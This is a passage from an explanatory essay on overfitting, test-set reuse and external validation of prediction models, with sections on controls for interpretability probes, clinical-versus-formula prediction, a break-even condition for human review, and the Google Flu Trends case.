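The models had 217 features, including psychiatric history, symptom scores, blood tests and the assigned treatment, as well as terms that let a feature's effect differ between drug and placebo. The main outcome was whether a patient met a standard definition of remission. The researchers used the elastic net, a regression that combines the ridge and lasso penalties. They tried 400 combinations of penalty settings for each trial and chose the best by ten-fold cross-validation, repeated ten times. They registered the study design in 2016, before they had access to the data.

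| Test | Mean balanced accuracy | Range | Models better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the training data | 0.72 | 0.66 to 0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Cross-validation within a trial | 0.60 | 0.56 to 0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| Trained on one trial, tested on another | 0.54 | 0.48 to 0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| Trained on four trials, tested on the fifth | 0.54 | 0.50 to 0.58 | 2 of 5 |

The pattern was the same with three other definitions of improvement. Random forests also showed it, except that their scores on the training data were even more inflated.

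The fall from 0.72 to 0.60 can't come from differences between trials, because both figures concern patients from the same trial. It is optimism caused by fitting noise. Noise was easy to fit because the trial of older adults had only 24 remissions among 99 patients, or about one event for every nine features. By the formula above, an unpenalised regression with 217 features and an R² of 0.10 would need about 18,400 patients.

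It is less clear that the models overfit in the strict sense, meaning that a less closely fitted model would do better on new cases. Chekroud and colleagues had already looked for such a model by trying 400 penalty settings and keeping the one with the best cross-validated performance. A model with far fewer features, all chosen in advance, might still have done better, but the study did not include one.

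The fall from 0.60 to 0.54 needs a different explanation, since noise in the weights should harm predictions for new patients from the same trial about as much as for patients from another. The 0.60 therefore already reflects most of the harm from fitted noise. It may not reflect all of it, because the folds that produced it were also used to choose the penalties, which probably makes the figure slightly too high. Nested cross-validation would have removed that doubt.

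Differences between the trials may account for the rest. Remission rates ranged from 24% among older adults to 47% among first-episode patients. Balanced accuracy depends on a cut-off, so it could fall just because remission is more or less common in the new trial, even if the model still ranks patients equally well. Chekroud and colleagues suggest that the patients may have been too different, that the trials may not have collected the right information (such as social circumstances), or that outcomes may depend on details of recruitment and treatment. A model trained on one trial can't learn the effect of a factor that was the same for every patient in that trial.

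The evidence for the first suggestion is weak, because predictions also failed between the most similar trials. The three successful pairs all came from the trials of adults aged 18 and over, but this pattern was not consistent across other definitions of improvement. Pooling four trials did not help, even though it gave the models more patients and more variety. This is evidence against a simple shortage of cases as the explanation, although even the pooled data had only about two remissions per feature.

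The models appeared to score 0.22 above the 0.50 expected from guessing. Fitted noise accounts for about 0.12 of that, and another 0.06 disappeared between trials. Even if the trials had not differed, the models would have scored only about 0.10 above guessing, which is a weak signal.

### Predictions that held up better

Later studies show that clinical models don't always fail in new places. Richter, Emden and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of clinical prediction models in mental health*, used the same kind of regression to predict the severity of depression. They fitted it with 76 features to 366 inpatients at one German hospital, where the cross-validated correlation between predicted and actual severity was 0.57. They then kept only the five most important features: neuroticism, extraversion, general functioning, physical complaints and emotional abuse in childhood. The five-feature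 model had a correlation of 0.60 (ranging from 0.48 to 0.73) across nine other samples with more than 2,600 people in total.

Choosing the five features on the training data could not bias the scores on the other samples, though it would have biased a cross-validated score. With 73 patients per feature, the model was also much less able to fit noise. The lowest correlation came from a general-population sample that had only two of the five features.

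However, this task was much easier than that of Chekroud and colleagues, because the model estimated how depressed people were at the time, partly from how well they were functioning then. Richter and colleagues instead trained models to identify patients who would be severely depressed both before and after treatment, and tested each model on a site left out of its training. The mean balanced accuracy was 0.66. Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.50 to 0.86 between sites, and only 91 patients had this outcome.

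Zhukovsky, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Treatment Outcome Prediction Across Antidepressant Treatment Trials in Depression*, provide a closer comparison. They predicted response to antidepressants in two trials, one American and one Canadian. A model with six features, such as age, employment and the initial severity of depression, had a balanced accuracy of 0.59 to 0.61 when they trained it on one trial and tested it on patients taking the drug in the other, a little better than the 0.54 for schizophrenia. But the model trained on the Canadian patients did equally well on Americans who took a placebo (0.59), so it was probably predicting improvement in general.

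Adding measurements of brain connectivity raised the cross-trial balanced accuracy to 0.63–0.65. The highest balanced accuracy from pretreatment data alone, 0.71, came from training and testing on different patients within the American trial. The connectivity models trained on the American patients also used variables derived from the Canadian ones, so their test on the Canadian trial was not fully independent. Zhukovsky and colleagues also did not correct these results for the number of models they tried. Adding the change in symptoms over the first two weeks of treatment worked better than adding brain scans, giving 0.66–0.69 without any brain measurements.

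Performance losses of very different sizes seem to be normal when models are tested on external data. *Application of artificial intelligence and psychosocial functioning in psychosis*, a review, found four studies with an external validation, and performance dropped in all of them. The loss was 2.3% in one study, and balanced accuracy fell from 78.9% to 59.3% in another. Many models have no external validation. *Multimodal AI-based systems in major depressive disorder*, another review, lists models of treatment outcome with nested cross-validated accuracies of 66% and 68% and no external test.

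### How a test set wears out

A held-out set gives a fair estimate the first time somebody uses it. Suppose an analyst tests 1,000 classifiers that guess by coin flip on the same 100 cases, half of which have the outcome. Their scores will have a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of five percentage points, and the best will score about 66%. This is the same selection problem as with Seldin's archers, except that the analyst is now using the test data to select.

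If the analyst fixed all of the models before seeing any score, we can limit the damage. For a single model and n test cases, Hoeffding's inequality says that the chance of its test error being more than ε away from its true error is at most 2exp(−2nε²). For M models, the chance that this happens to at least one of them is at most M times as large. Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives:

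ε = √(ln(2M/δ) / (2n))

With probability at least 1 − δ, every one of the M test errors is within ε of the true error. For δ = 0.05:

| Models | 100 test cases | 1,000 test cases | 10,000 test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.136 | 0.043 | 0.014 |
| 1,000 | 0.230 | 0.073 | 0.023 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.296 | 0.094 | 0.030 |

The uncertainty in each model's measured error depends on the logarithm of the number of models compared, so going from a thousand models to a million adds little to it. With 10,000 test cases, an analyst could compare a million models and still know the error of each to within three percentage points.

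This guarantee no longer holds if the analyst chooses new models after seeing earlier scores. Suppose the analyst reverses the answers of each of the 1,000 coin-flipping classifiers that scored below 50%, then combines all 1,000 by majority vote. Each voter agrees with about 54% of the test outcomes on average. Because the voters' errors are independent, the majority is right on about 99% of the 100 test cases, but it will be right on only half of any new ones. The analyst has tested only 1,001 models, but built the last one using the scores of the other 1,000, which together were enough to recover nearly all of the test outcomes.

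We can extend the bound to such cases by counting every model the analyst might have tried. If each model depends only on whether the earlier ones beat some target, there are two possible second models, four possible third models, and about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible models in a series of 1,000. With 10,000 test cases, ε then rises from 0.023 to 0.187. It grows roughly with the square root of the number of tests, rather than the square root of the logarithm of that number.

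Dwork and colleagues (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, demonstrated the problem with a more ordinary procedure. They generated random features and random outcomes, and kept features whose correlation with the outcome looked similar in the training and held-out data. A classifier using 500 of these features scored about 63% on the held-out data, although its true accuracy was 50%. They proposed that analysts access the held-out data only through a program. If a model's training and held-out scores are close, the program returns only the training score. Otherwise it returns the held-out score with random noise added. Because the analyst learns little about the held-out cases, they stay useful for many more tests. However, the method needs a large held-out set and stops working after the two scores have differed widely too many times.

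Public competitions can be used to check whether reusing test data leads to overfitting. On Kaggle, entrants can repeatedly check their models against one part of the test data, while the organisers keep another part for the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared the two scores in more than 100 competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) tested models on new images collected for a dataset that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. The new images were probably harder, since a fall caused by reuse should have erased much of the most recent models' lead.

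One reason may be that competitors submit similar models. As Seldin notes, the number of candidate rules matters less than their variety, because chance tends to raise or lower the scores of similar rules together. Competitors are also trying to find real patterns, and their test sets often contain thousands of cases. A hospital that compares 50 quite different models on 100 patients is more likely to pick one that scored well by chance. If all 50 were no better than coin flips, the best would still score about 61%.

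### Controls for probes

Researchers also fit feature-based models to the internal computations of other AI models. A language model represents each sentence as long lists of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses these activations as features, for example to predict whether a film review is positive. If the probe is accurate, researchers may conclude that the language model has learned to represent sentiment.

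One layer of a language model can easily have more activations than the study has sentences, so a probe needs the same tests as a loan model. But a probe can pass them and still mislead, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) explains. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis that didn't correct for multiple comparisons found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures.

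The paper repeats this with a version of the language model BERT whose weights are random, so it has learned nothing. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and looked for correlations between sentiment and patterns in the activations. Some were significant at the 5% level, as expected from so many tests, and the researchers note that correcting for the number of tests would probably remove them. However, a probe trained on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than chance in cross-validation.

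The second result needn't be overfitting. A random network still turns different words into different numbers, so its activations contain information about which words a sentence includes. The probe can then learn by itself that words like "awful" predict a bad review. Similarly, the random genes did predict survival in breast cancer, even though the explanation attached to the prediction was wrong.

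Exposing this mistake requires training the same probe on random networks of the same design. If the probe reaches 85% accuracy on the real network and about 80% on random ones, only the five-point difference is evidence that training produced anything relevant. Shuffling the labels would not expose the mistake, because it breaks the link between words and sentiment, so the probe's accuracy falls to chance and the original result looks sound. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with random networks into a formal test and reports that it removes some false discoveries about probes and makes many of the remaining effects much smaller.

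A different kind of shuffling checks whether the probe is memorising words. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Held-out sentences contain mostly familiar words, so a flexible probe can do well on them even though the task is meaningless. They recommend probes that do well on the real task and badly on the meaningless one.

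The 2025 paper cites recent work in which popular methods other than probes also gave plausible explanations of random networks. These include sparse autoencoders, which try to break each activation down into a few understandable features, and methods that look for the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour. The paper also warns that several incompatible explanations may fit the same network equally well, which a comparison with random networks cannot resolve. An accurate probe also does not prove that the network uses the information the probe detects. Researchers have to change or remove that information and see whether the network's behaviour changes.

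### What can pass every test

Suppose the lender's model does well in nested cross-validation, has a calibration slope of 1, beats all of its shuffled versions, and predicts equally well on another bank's old loans. Serious overfitting is then very unlikely, at least if the lender used the second bank's loans only once, but the model could still have several other faults.

Even the external validation will miss leakage, shortcuts and wrong targets if both banks' files share them. For example, both files might count the debt collectors' letters, or record repayment but not where the money came from.

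Errors that affect only a small group are also hard to detect. If 20 of 1,000 test cases are students, and the model gives them a 0.70 chance of repaying when the true figure is 0.60, the standard error of their repayment rate is about 0.10, as large as the error itself. Detecting the error reliably would take roughly 170 students, and it would hardly change the overall score. The lender would also have to think of checking students separately, because testing every possible group would be another search that turns up differences due to chance.

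The tests also can't reveal applicant E's unrecorded illness. All the test loans are old, so if a new law or a recession changes who repays, the lender will find out from the tests only after enough new loans have been repaid or defaulted on.

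## The argument for human review, premise by premise

The case for human review starts from the faults that can pass every test on data. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. Some of a model's errors survive testing.
2. A reviewer knows things that the features omit.
3. The reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones.
4. The reviewer acts on that difference.

The conclusion is that human review reduces error. Hardly anyone disputes that errors survive testing, and reviewers often have extra information. The weakest premise is that a reviewer can tell which outputs are wrong, because a reviewer can be quite good at this and still make the decisions worse.

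### Errors that survive testing

In the mid-1990s, an American research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate model on the test data, but Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the researchers still decided it was too dangerous to use. Another model, trained on the same data, had learned a pattern that could have led hospitals to send the wrong patients home.

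One objection is that better tests could solve this without a reviewer. Testing the lender's model on this month's applicants would expose the problem with the debt collectors' letters, and testing an X-ray model in another hospital would expose many shortcuts. Also, much of the error that remains after testing is noise, which a reviewer can reduce only by finding information that the features omit.

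A better test may require outcomes that don't exist yet. A lender needs years to learn who repays a five-year loan. In medicine, some outcomes may never exist, because finding out how patients would do without hospital care means sending some of them home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), point out that it is usually unethical to change or randomise patients' care just to collect better training data. Some errors therefore survive testing, although we can't tell from this how many of them a person could catch.

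### A professor with a broken leg

The best-known support for the idea that a reviewer knows more than the features capture is an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who mostly defended formulas. He introduced it in 1954 and gave a fuller version in *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* (1957). In the example, a sociologist has an equation that predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema on a given night, using age, academic subject and a score for introversion. For Professor X it gives a probability of 0.90, but no sensible person would stick to that figure after the family doctor mentions that Professor X has just broken his leg.

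The equation does not account for broken legs because they are rare. Meehl's sociologist had 500 cases for fitting the equation and 250 for testing it, and none involved a broken leg. If one person in 1,000 has a broken leg at any time, almost half of all samples of 750 people will include no one with a broken leg, and finding ten would take about 10,000 cases. The doctor needs no sample, because everyone already knows that someone with a broken leg is unlikely to go out for the evening. A modeller could add a column for broken legs, but nobody can list in advance every rare event that might keep someone at home.

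Meehl did not think that most expert hunches were like this. A broken leg is easy to verify, practically settles the question, affects nearly everybody the same way, and requires no disputed theory to interpret. A therapist's reading of a patient's dream has none of these advantages. In the loan example, applicant E's illness comes fairly close to a broken leg if he has a doctor's letter, but a loan officer's feeling that he seemed evasive does not. The illness is less decisive than a broken leg because some ill people do repay.

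Meehl quotes an older and more sweeping version of the claim from the psychologist Gordon Allport, who objected to reasoning that a delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending because 80% of such delinquents do. Allport thought that this particular delinquent was certain either to reoffend or not to, and that someone who knew all the causes could say which. That may be true, but nobody knows all the causes. A judge who can't tell which delinquents will reoffend will make the fewest errors by predicting that all of them will. A delinquent's uniqueness improves the prediction only if the judge has learned something specific that distinguishes that delinquent from the others.

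### Why asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients

The pneumonia researchers were worried by a pattern they found using a program that produced readable rules. One rule said that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. Caruana remarks that nobody needs medical training to question this, but doctors had to explain it. Although they considered asthma a serious risk factor, they said the pattern was probably real. Patients with asthma tend to notice breathing trouble early and go to hospital sooner, where staff often sent them straight to intensive care. This worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other pneumonia patients.

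An invented example shows why a held-out test could not reveal the problem. Suppose 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care, but 20% would die at home. The training and test data contain only the treated patients, so a model that predicts 5% has the lowest possible error on both. Its average squared error for these patients is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. If a doctor corrects the prediction to 20%, the error on the test data rises to 0.07, even though 20% is the right figure for deciding whom to send home.

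The rule therefore wasn't a result of overfitting. The link between asthma and survival came from the way hospitals treated people, and it would have appeared again in another 10,000 patients from the same hospitals. A simpler model or a stronger penalty would not have fixed the problem. The model had the wrong target, because the data recorded deaths under the usual care and the decision required the risk without it. Caruana gives the example of an insurer that wants to predict deaths under the usual care. It should use the asthma pattern because the pattern makes its predictions more accurate, even though the same weight is dangerous when used for the decision about care.

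The rule-based program was less accurate than the neural network, but people could read it. The researchers assumed that the network had also learned that asthma lowers risk, and they knew several ways to correct this. They decided against using the network because they couldn't see what else it had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also got especially intensive care, for example, the network might have recommended sending them home too. The researchers chose logistic regression instead, although on one of the project's datasets its AUC was 0.77, compared with 0.86 for the network. The regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct that by changing the weight.

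Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, and fitted a generalised additive model, which has a separate curve for each feature showing how much each value adds to or subtracts from the log-odds of death. Their model also included ten terms for pairs of features. It had an AUC of 0.857 on the test data, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, so on these patients using a readable model did not reduce accuracy.

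Asthma, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain all lowered the risk in the new model, probably for similar reasons, and nobody in the original project had noticed the last two patterns. The doctors of the 1990s presumably knew enough to explain them, but the program had not produced a rule about them, so the question never came up. Reading the curves also revealed that the recorded heart rate was zero for 91% of patients and never between 40 and 120, apparently because staff had entered every normal heart rate as zero.

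To repair the model, an expert can set the asthma term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Caruana advises against deleting the asthma column before training. He doesn't say why, but related features such as wheezing would probably absorb part of the pattern and make it harder to find. The expert has to use judgement to choose the new value, because the data contain few or no untreated patients with asthma from which to estimate it.

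This is good evidence that a person can find a dangerous error that passes a held-out test, but it is one striking case, and nobody counted how many other patterns the reviewers misread or missed. It supports model review more than case review. An admitting doctor might well have ignored a low score for a patient with asthma, but doctors would have had to do so for every such patient, while a single edit to the model corrects all the predictions at once. Katsikopoulos and Canellas, in *Decoding human behavior with big data?*, add that a reviewer needs some theory of the subject to diagnose a failure. Their example is a program that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Users who didn't know which animal is more likely to live outdoors would not understand why the program failed on other photographs or how to fix it.

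### Formulas compared with experts

Experts mostly don't make better predictions than models, even though they know things the models don't. Meehl's 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, covered about 20 studies that compared experts' informal judgement with a formula, on questions such as how psychiatric patients would respond to treatment. The formula did at least as well in every study, even though many of the formulas were far from the best possible. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) reported nearly 100 comparisons, with the same result in virtually all of them.

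In a study by Lewis Goldberg, clinicians used a personality test to decide whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg's rule adds three of the test's scores, subtracts two others and compares the result with a fixed number. It was right for 70% of the patients. The clinicians averaged 62%, and the best of them reached 67%.

*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%, and the rest were close to ties. The formulas' advantage did not depend on how experienced the experts were. A modest advantage or a tie, the usual result, is still impressive for a method that costs almost nothing to apply.

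The formulas don't need optimal weights. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), found that "improper" models, such as those that give every feature the same weight, also tended to predict better than clinical intuition. Equal weights have an advantage when there are few cases, because they aren't fitted to the data and so can't absorb its noise. But someone still has to decide which features to include and whether each should raise or lower the prediction. Dawes thought experts were good at this, and much better at it than at combining the information.

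### Simple rules and bail

Jung, Concannon and colleagues made a more recent comparison in *Simple rules to guide expert classifications* (2020). They selected a few features, fit a lasso regression to them, and rounded the weights to small whole numbers to produce rules that a person can apply in their head. They tested this method in 22 domains, but in 21 of them they compared the rules only with other models, not with people. On these 21 datasets, rules with at most five features and weights from −3 to 3 had an average AUC of 0.87, about the same as logistic regression with all the features. Random forests reached 0.92.

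The remaining domain was bail. In the American city they studied, a judge decides whether a defendant can go home before trial without bail, and the law there allows the judge to consider only the risk that the defendant will fail to appear in court. Jung and colleagues used 165,000 non-violent cases to build and test a rule with two features:

| Age | Points | Court dates missed before | Points |
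|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20 | 3 | None | 0 |
| 21 to 30 | 2 | One | 2 |
| 31 to 50 | 1 | Two or more | 3 |
| 51 or over | 0 | | |

The rule releases anyone with three points or fewer. A 40-year-old who has missed one court date gets three points and is released, while a 25-year-old with the same record gets four and has to post bail. Judges released 69% of defendants, and 13.3% of all defendants later failed to appear. Jung and colleagues estimate that the rule would release 79%, with 13.0% failing to appear. About a third fewer people would then have to post bail. Models that used all 64 available features did little or no better.

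The judges could see the defendants and hear their lawyers, while the rule used only two facts about each person. This seems to count against the claim that extra knowledge improves decisions. Part of the explanation is that the judges were inconsistent. Some released more than 90% of defendants and others only half, so a defendant's chance of release depended heavily on the judge.

The estimate is uncertain, though, because nobody knows whether the people the judges held would have appeared if released. Jung and colleagues had to predict this with a model, and a judge may have held someone for a good reason that the records don't mention. They therefore recalculated the result on the assumption that some unrecorded fact doubles the odds of release and also doubles or halves the odds of failing to appear. The estimated failure rate typically moved by only half a percentage point. With a factor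 of three instead of two, it moved by about one point. Ordinary hidden information would therefore not change the estimate much, but the calculation does not cover a few rare facts that each decide a case completely. Judges may also have had other aims, such as public safety, whether or not the law allowed them. In that case, the comparison measures judges against a goal they were not pursuing.

The study also includes a small example of model review. An earlier version of the rule had five features and gave three points for unstable housing. That score may have been statistically correct, but it would have made things worse for poorer defendants. After talking to experts in the prosecutor's office, the researchers kept only age and missed court dates.

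### What the comparisons leave open

Defenders of human review reply that these studies compared an expert with a formula, often using the same records, whereas a reviewer starts from the model's output and adds what it lacks. Someone who combines twenty scores badly may still notice a plaster cast that the model has no data on. The few studies in which experts outperformed the formula fit this reply fairly well. Meehl thought the most likely explanation for those results was some mixture of chance and the extra data the experts had received.

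That reply is fair, because the comparisons don't refute the claim that reviewers have useful extra knowledge. But they do show that extra information is not enough to make reviewers more accurate. The emergency doctors who treated bleeding in the gut also knew things that the Glasgow-Blatchford score did not include, and were still less accurate overall. In the studies that Grove and colleagues collected, experts did relatively worse when they had the results of a clinical interview, even though one might expect an interview to reveal exceptional facts like a broken leg.

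Rare facts also have a limited effect on total error. Suppose that two cases in 1,000 contain a broken leg, that the model gets both wrong, and that the reviewer always corrects them. If the model is right in 900 of the cases, the reviewer cancels the whole benefit by wrongly overturning two of those 900, or 0.22%. Dawes, Faust and Meehl believed that clinicians, left to themselves, find too many exceptions and make more bad corrections than good ones. They suggested that more cautious clinicians might gain an advantage over the formula, but said that nobody had studied this properly.

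### The break-even condition

A reviewer who is eight times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one can still lower a model's accuracy if the model is usually right. Suppose a model chooses between two possible outputs and is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. A reviewer then overturns 40% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the right ones. This corrects 0.40 × 100 = 40 cases but introduces 0.05 × 900 = 45 new errors, so accuracy falls from 90% to 89.5%.

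In general, let N be the number of cases, a the model's accuracy, c the share of errors that the reviewer corrects, and h the share of correct outputs that the reviewer overturns. The number of correct decisions changes by:

N × [c(1 − a) − ha]

This is positive only if:

c/h > a/(1 − a)

With an accuracy of 90%, the right-hand side is 9, so a ratio of 8 is slightly too low. The reviewer in the example would break even by overturning 4.4% of the correct outputs instead of 5%. The requirement rises steeply as the model improves:

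| Model's accuracy | c/h must exceed | Change per 1,000 cases with c = 40% and h = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | +130 |
| 80% | 4 | +40 |
| 90% | 9 | −5 |
| 95% | 19 | −27.5 |
| 99% | 99 | −45.5 |

The last column probably overstates how well a reviewer of a very good model would do, because the errors such a model still makes are likely to be on cases that people also find hard.

Put more simply, review reduces the number of errors if more than half of the overrides are right. In the example, 40 of the 85 overrides are right, or 47%. A reviewer should therefore overturn an output only when the model is more likely wrong than right in that case. If the model is 90% accurate, a vague doubt seldom justifies an override.

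A reviewer can therefore satisfy all four premises, as ordinarily understood, and still make matters worse. The reviewer in the example knows something extra, distinguishes wrong outputs from right ones far better than chance, and acts on the difference. For the conclusion to follow, the third premise must require that the reviewer's ability to tell them apart exceeds the break-even ratio.

One reply in favour of review is that some errors do more harm than others. The 10% cut-off for the ovarian tumour model treats one missed cancer as equivalent to nine unnecessary operations. On that scale, changing "benign" to "operate" is worthwhile if the chance of cancer is above 10%, so these overrides can do good on balance even if most of them are wrong. An override that cancels an operation is worthwhile only if the chance that the tumour is benign is above 90%. Whoever sets up a review should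 therefore decide how heavily to weigh each kind of error before counting gains and losses.

The other reply is that nobody has to review every case with the same suspicion. Suppose that the model's accuracy is 60% on 200 borderline cases and 97.5% on the other 800, which still makes 90% overall. With the same reviewer:

| Cases | Model right | Errors corrected | Correct outputs overturned | Net change |
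|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 borderline | 120 | 32 | 6 | +26 |
| 800 others | 780 | 8 | 39 | −31 |
| All 1,000 | 900 | 40 | 45 | −5 |

Limiting the review to borderline cases turns a loss of 5 into a gain of 26. This works only if the model's probabilities correctly identify the borderline cases.

In practice, few organisations know c and h. A loan officer who refuses an applicant never finds out whether that person would have repaid, so most wrongful refusals go unnoticed, but it is easy to see when someone the officer approved against the model's advice defaults. Without some way to learn the missing outcomes, such as approving a small random share of the refused applicants, a reviewer can't learn from experience how often the overrides are right.

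### Acting on a doubt

The last premise is that reviewers act on the errors they find. In its favour, doctors and judges usually have the authority to depart from the model and are responsible for the result. The main objection is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Reviewers may also be short of time or afraid of having to justify an override that turns out badly. Experiments have found that some people override a model too often and others defer to it too much.

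Overriding the model less often can help if the reviewer is selective. If the reviewer in the example dropped half of the overrides at random, both effects would halve, to 20 cases gained and 22.5 lost, and the review would still do slight harm. But if the reviewer dropped only the overrides based on weaker doubts, and ended up correcting 20% of the errors and overturning 1% of the correct outputs, the review would gain 20 cases and lose nine. Dawes, Faust and Meehl had this kind of cautious reviewer in mind. Jung and colleagues similarly recommend allowing overrides in exceptional cases, and warn that overrides can reduce accuracy.

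A reviewer who never overrides anything costs money without changing any decisions. The review may also do harm if it reassures people enough that they stop testing the model.

### Reviewing an overfitted model

Overfitting is a hard case for this argument because no single prediction reveals it. Suppose the lender's model has fitted noise and gives certain applicants a 0.85 chance of repaying when the true figure is 0.75. If one of them defaults, that is only weak evidence of overfitting, since 15% of such applicants would default even if the model were right.

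A loan officer would need to see many outcomes to notice the error. Of ten such applicants, the model predicts that 8.5 will repay and on average 7.5 do, a difference that chance could easily explain. Of 200, it predicts that 170 will repay and about 150 do. The standard error is about five, so the gap is now obvious. But anyone with a spreadsheet can make this comparison without expert knowledge of lending. The comparison also doesn't reveal the cause, because a recession could produce the same gap.

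Case review can still reduce the damage, even if the reviewer has never heard of overfitting. Suppose fitted noise has lowered a model's accuracy from 90% to 80%. The reviewer who did slight harm before now corrects 80 errors and overturns 40 correct outputs, a gain of 40 cases in 1,000. Replacing the model with the 90% accurate one would gain 100 cases without any reviewer. So review can look successful because the model is bad, when it would be better to fix the model.

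Reviewing only the borderline cases also works less well here, because an overfitted model's predictions tend to be too extreme. In the earlier example with a calibration slope of 0.5, one in four of the 90% predictions is wrong, rather than one in ten. A reviewer who sees only predictions near 50% will never see those errors.

Finding the cause requires reviewing the model, accumulating outcomes, or both. A model reviewer can ask how many features the analyst tried, how many cases had the outcome, and whether a simpler model does better on held-out data. These questions are mostly statistical, and it is less clear whether knowledge of the subject helps a reviewer recognise fitted noise. The pneumonia model contains a relevant example.

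In the curve for age, the risk of death rises steeply from about 66 to 90, levels off, and then seems to drop after 100. Caruana and colleagues suspected, on statistical grounds, that the drop came from mild overfitting. There were very few patients aged 95 or over, and when they refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data, the curve varied so much at these ages that the risk could just as well have been constant. In a footnote, they suggested a medical reason the drop might be real, which is that people who live past 100 may be unusually robust.

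The same curve has small jumps at 67 and 86. The first might be real, because many people retire at about 65 and their activity and health insurance change. The second might mean that doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or it might be another artefact. Someone who knows a lot about medicine and society can find a plausible explanation for almost any jump, including one that is only noise.

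Caruana may have changed his mind about the drop. In his slides *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) warns that jumps at round numbers are almost always due to "human/social/policy effects". He proposes to fix the drop by forcing the predicted risk never to fall with age, but describes the original model as correct for an insurer, which suggests that he had come to see the drop as real. For decisions about admission, the fix makes sense whether or not the drop is real, since nobody wants to send a 101-year-old home because of that curve. The way to find out whether the drop was overfitting is to train the model on another sample and see whether the drop comes back, as Caruana and colleagues proposed in 2015 for the jump at 86.

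## Whether people can recognise a feature that fits only noise

Reviewers often check a model by reading its list of features and weights and removing the features that make no sense. This removes fitted noise only if the noise looks senseless, but any feature can match the outcomes by chance. In a small set of loans, a borrower's years in the job are as likely to match the outcomes by chance as the number of letters in their surname, but a reviewer would remove only the surname feature.

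### Google Flu Trends

Google launched Flu Trends in November 2008 to estimate what share of visits to American doctors were for flu-like illness, a week or two before the official figures came out. Its candidate features were 50 million common Google searches. The engineers counted how often people made each search every week, and tested each one separately against figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. They had 128 weeks of data for nine regions, or 1,152 data points. They ranked the searches by cross-validated correlation with the CDC figures, then added them up from the top of the list, and found that the total of the first 45 fit best.

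*Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, the paper that introduced the method, reports that performance dropped steeply when the engineers added the 81st search on the list, "oscar nominations". "High school basketball", another odd entry, was also in the top 100. The paper describes an automatic cut-off at 45 searches, which excluded both terms, although critics later described the developers as weeding out such terms by hand.

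If the 1,152 data points had been independent and all 50 million candidate searches pure noise, the best search would have had a correlation of only about 0.16 with flu, compared with 0.90 for the finished model. But flu figures are far from independent, because one week resembles the next and the regions have their epidemics at about the same time. If the 1,152 points held only as much information as 20 independent ones, the best of 50 million useless searches would reach about 0.9. Many searches also rise every winter for reasons unrelated to flu. Searches about basketball are better described as a shortcut than as noise, because their link with flu season returns every year.

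People did review the list. The engineers chose not to remove unrelated searches beforehand, partly because finding such searches at the top would have told them that the method was invalid. They judged the 45 selected searches to be consistently related to flu. The model also passed a test on 42 later weeks, with an average correlation of 0.97. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, recall that the results on held-out data "suggested that we were not over-fitting". (Three of the four worked at Google and one at the CDC.)

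Swine flu arrived in the spring of 2009, outside the usual season. From March to August, the correlation between the model's estimates and the CDC figures was only 0.29. It recovered to 0.92 in the second wave, but the estimates were much too low. In September, Google introduced an updated model, fitted partly to data from the pandemic. Cook and colleagues compare what people were searching for in the two models, by share of search volume:

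| Type of search | Original model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|
| Complications of flu and their symptoms | 48% | 17% |
| Symptoms of flu | 8% | 69% |
| Related diseases, such as strep throat | 16% | under 1% |
| Antibiotics | 12% | 0% |
| Cold and flu remedies | 12% | 4% |
| Names for flu | under 1% | 3% |

A doctor reading the original list would have had little reason to remove anything, because pneumonia and bronchitis are well-known complications of flu. Before 2009, searches for the symptoms of flu, bronchitis and pneumonia had all tracked the CDC figures closely. During the pandemic, "symptoms of flu" still did, but the other two gave estimates that were clearly too low. A reviewer could not have predicted from the terms' meaning or past performance which of the three would stay accurate. Cook and colleagues also note that people may search differently in summer, and that the share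 of sick people who went to a doctor changed during the pandemic, so the features may not be the only cause of the low estimates.

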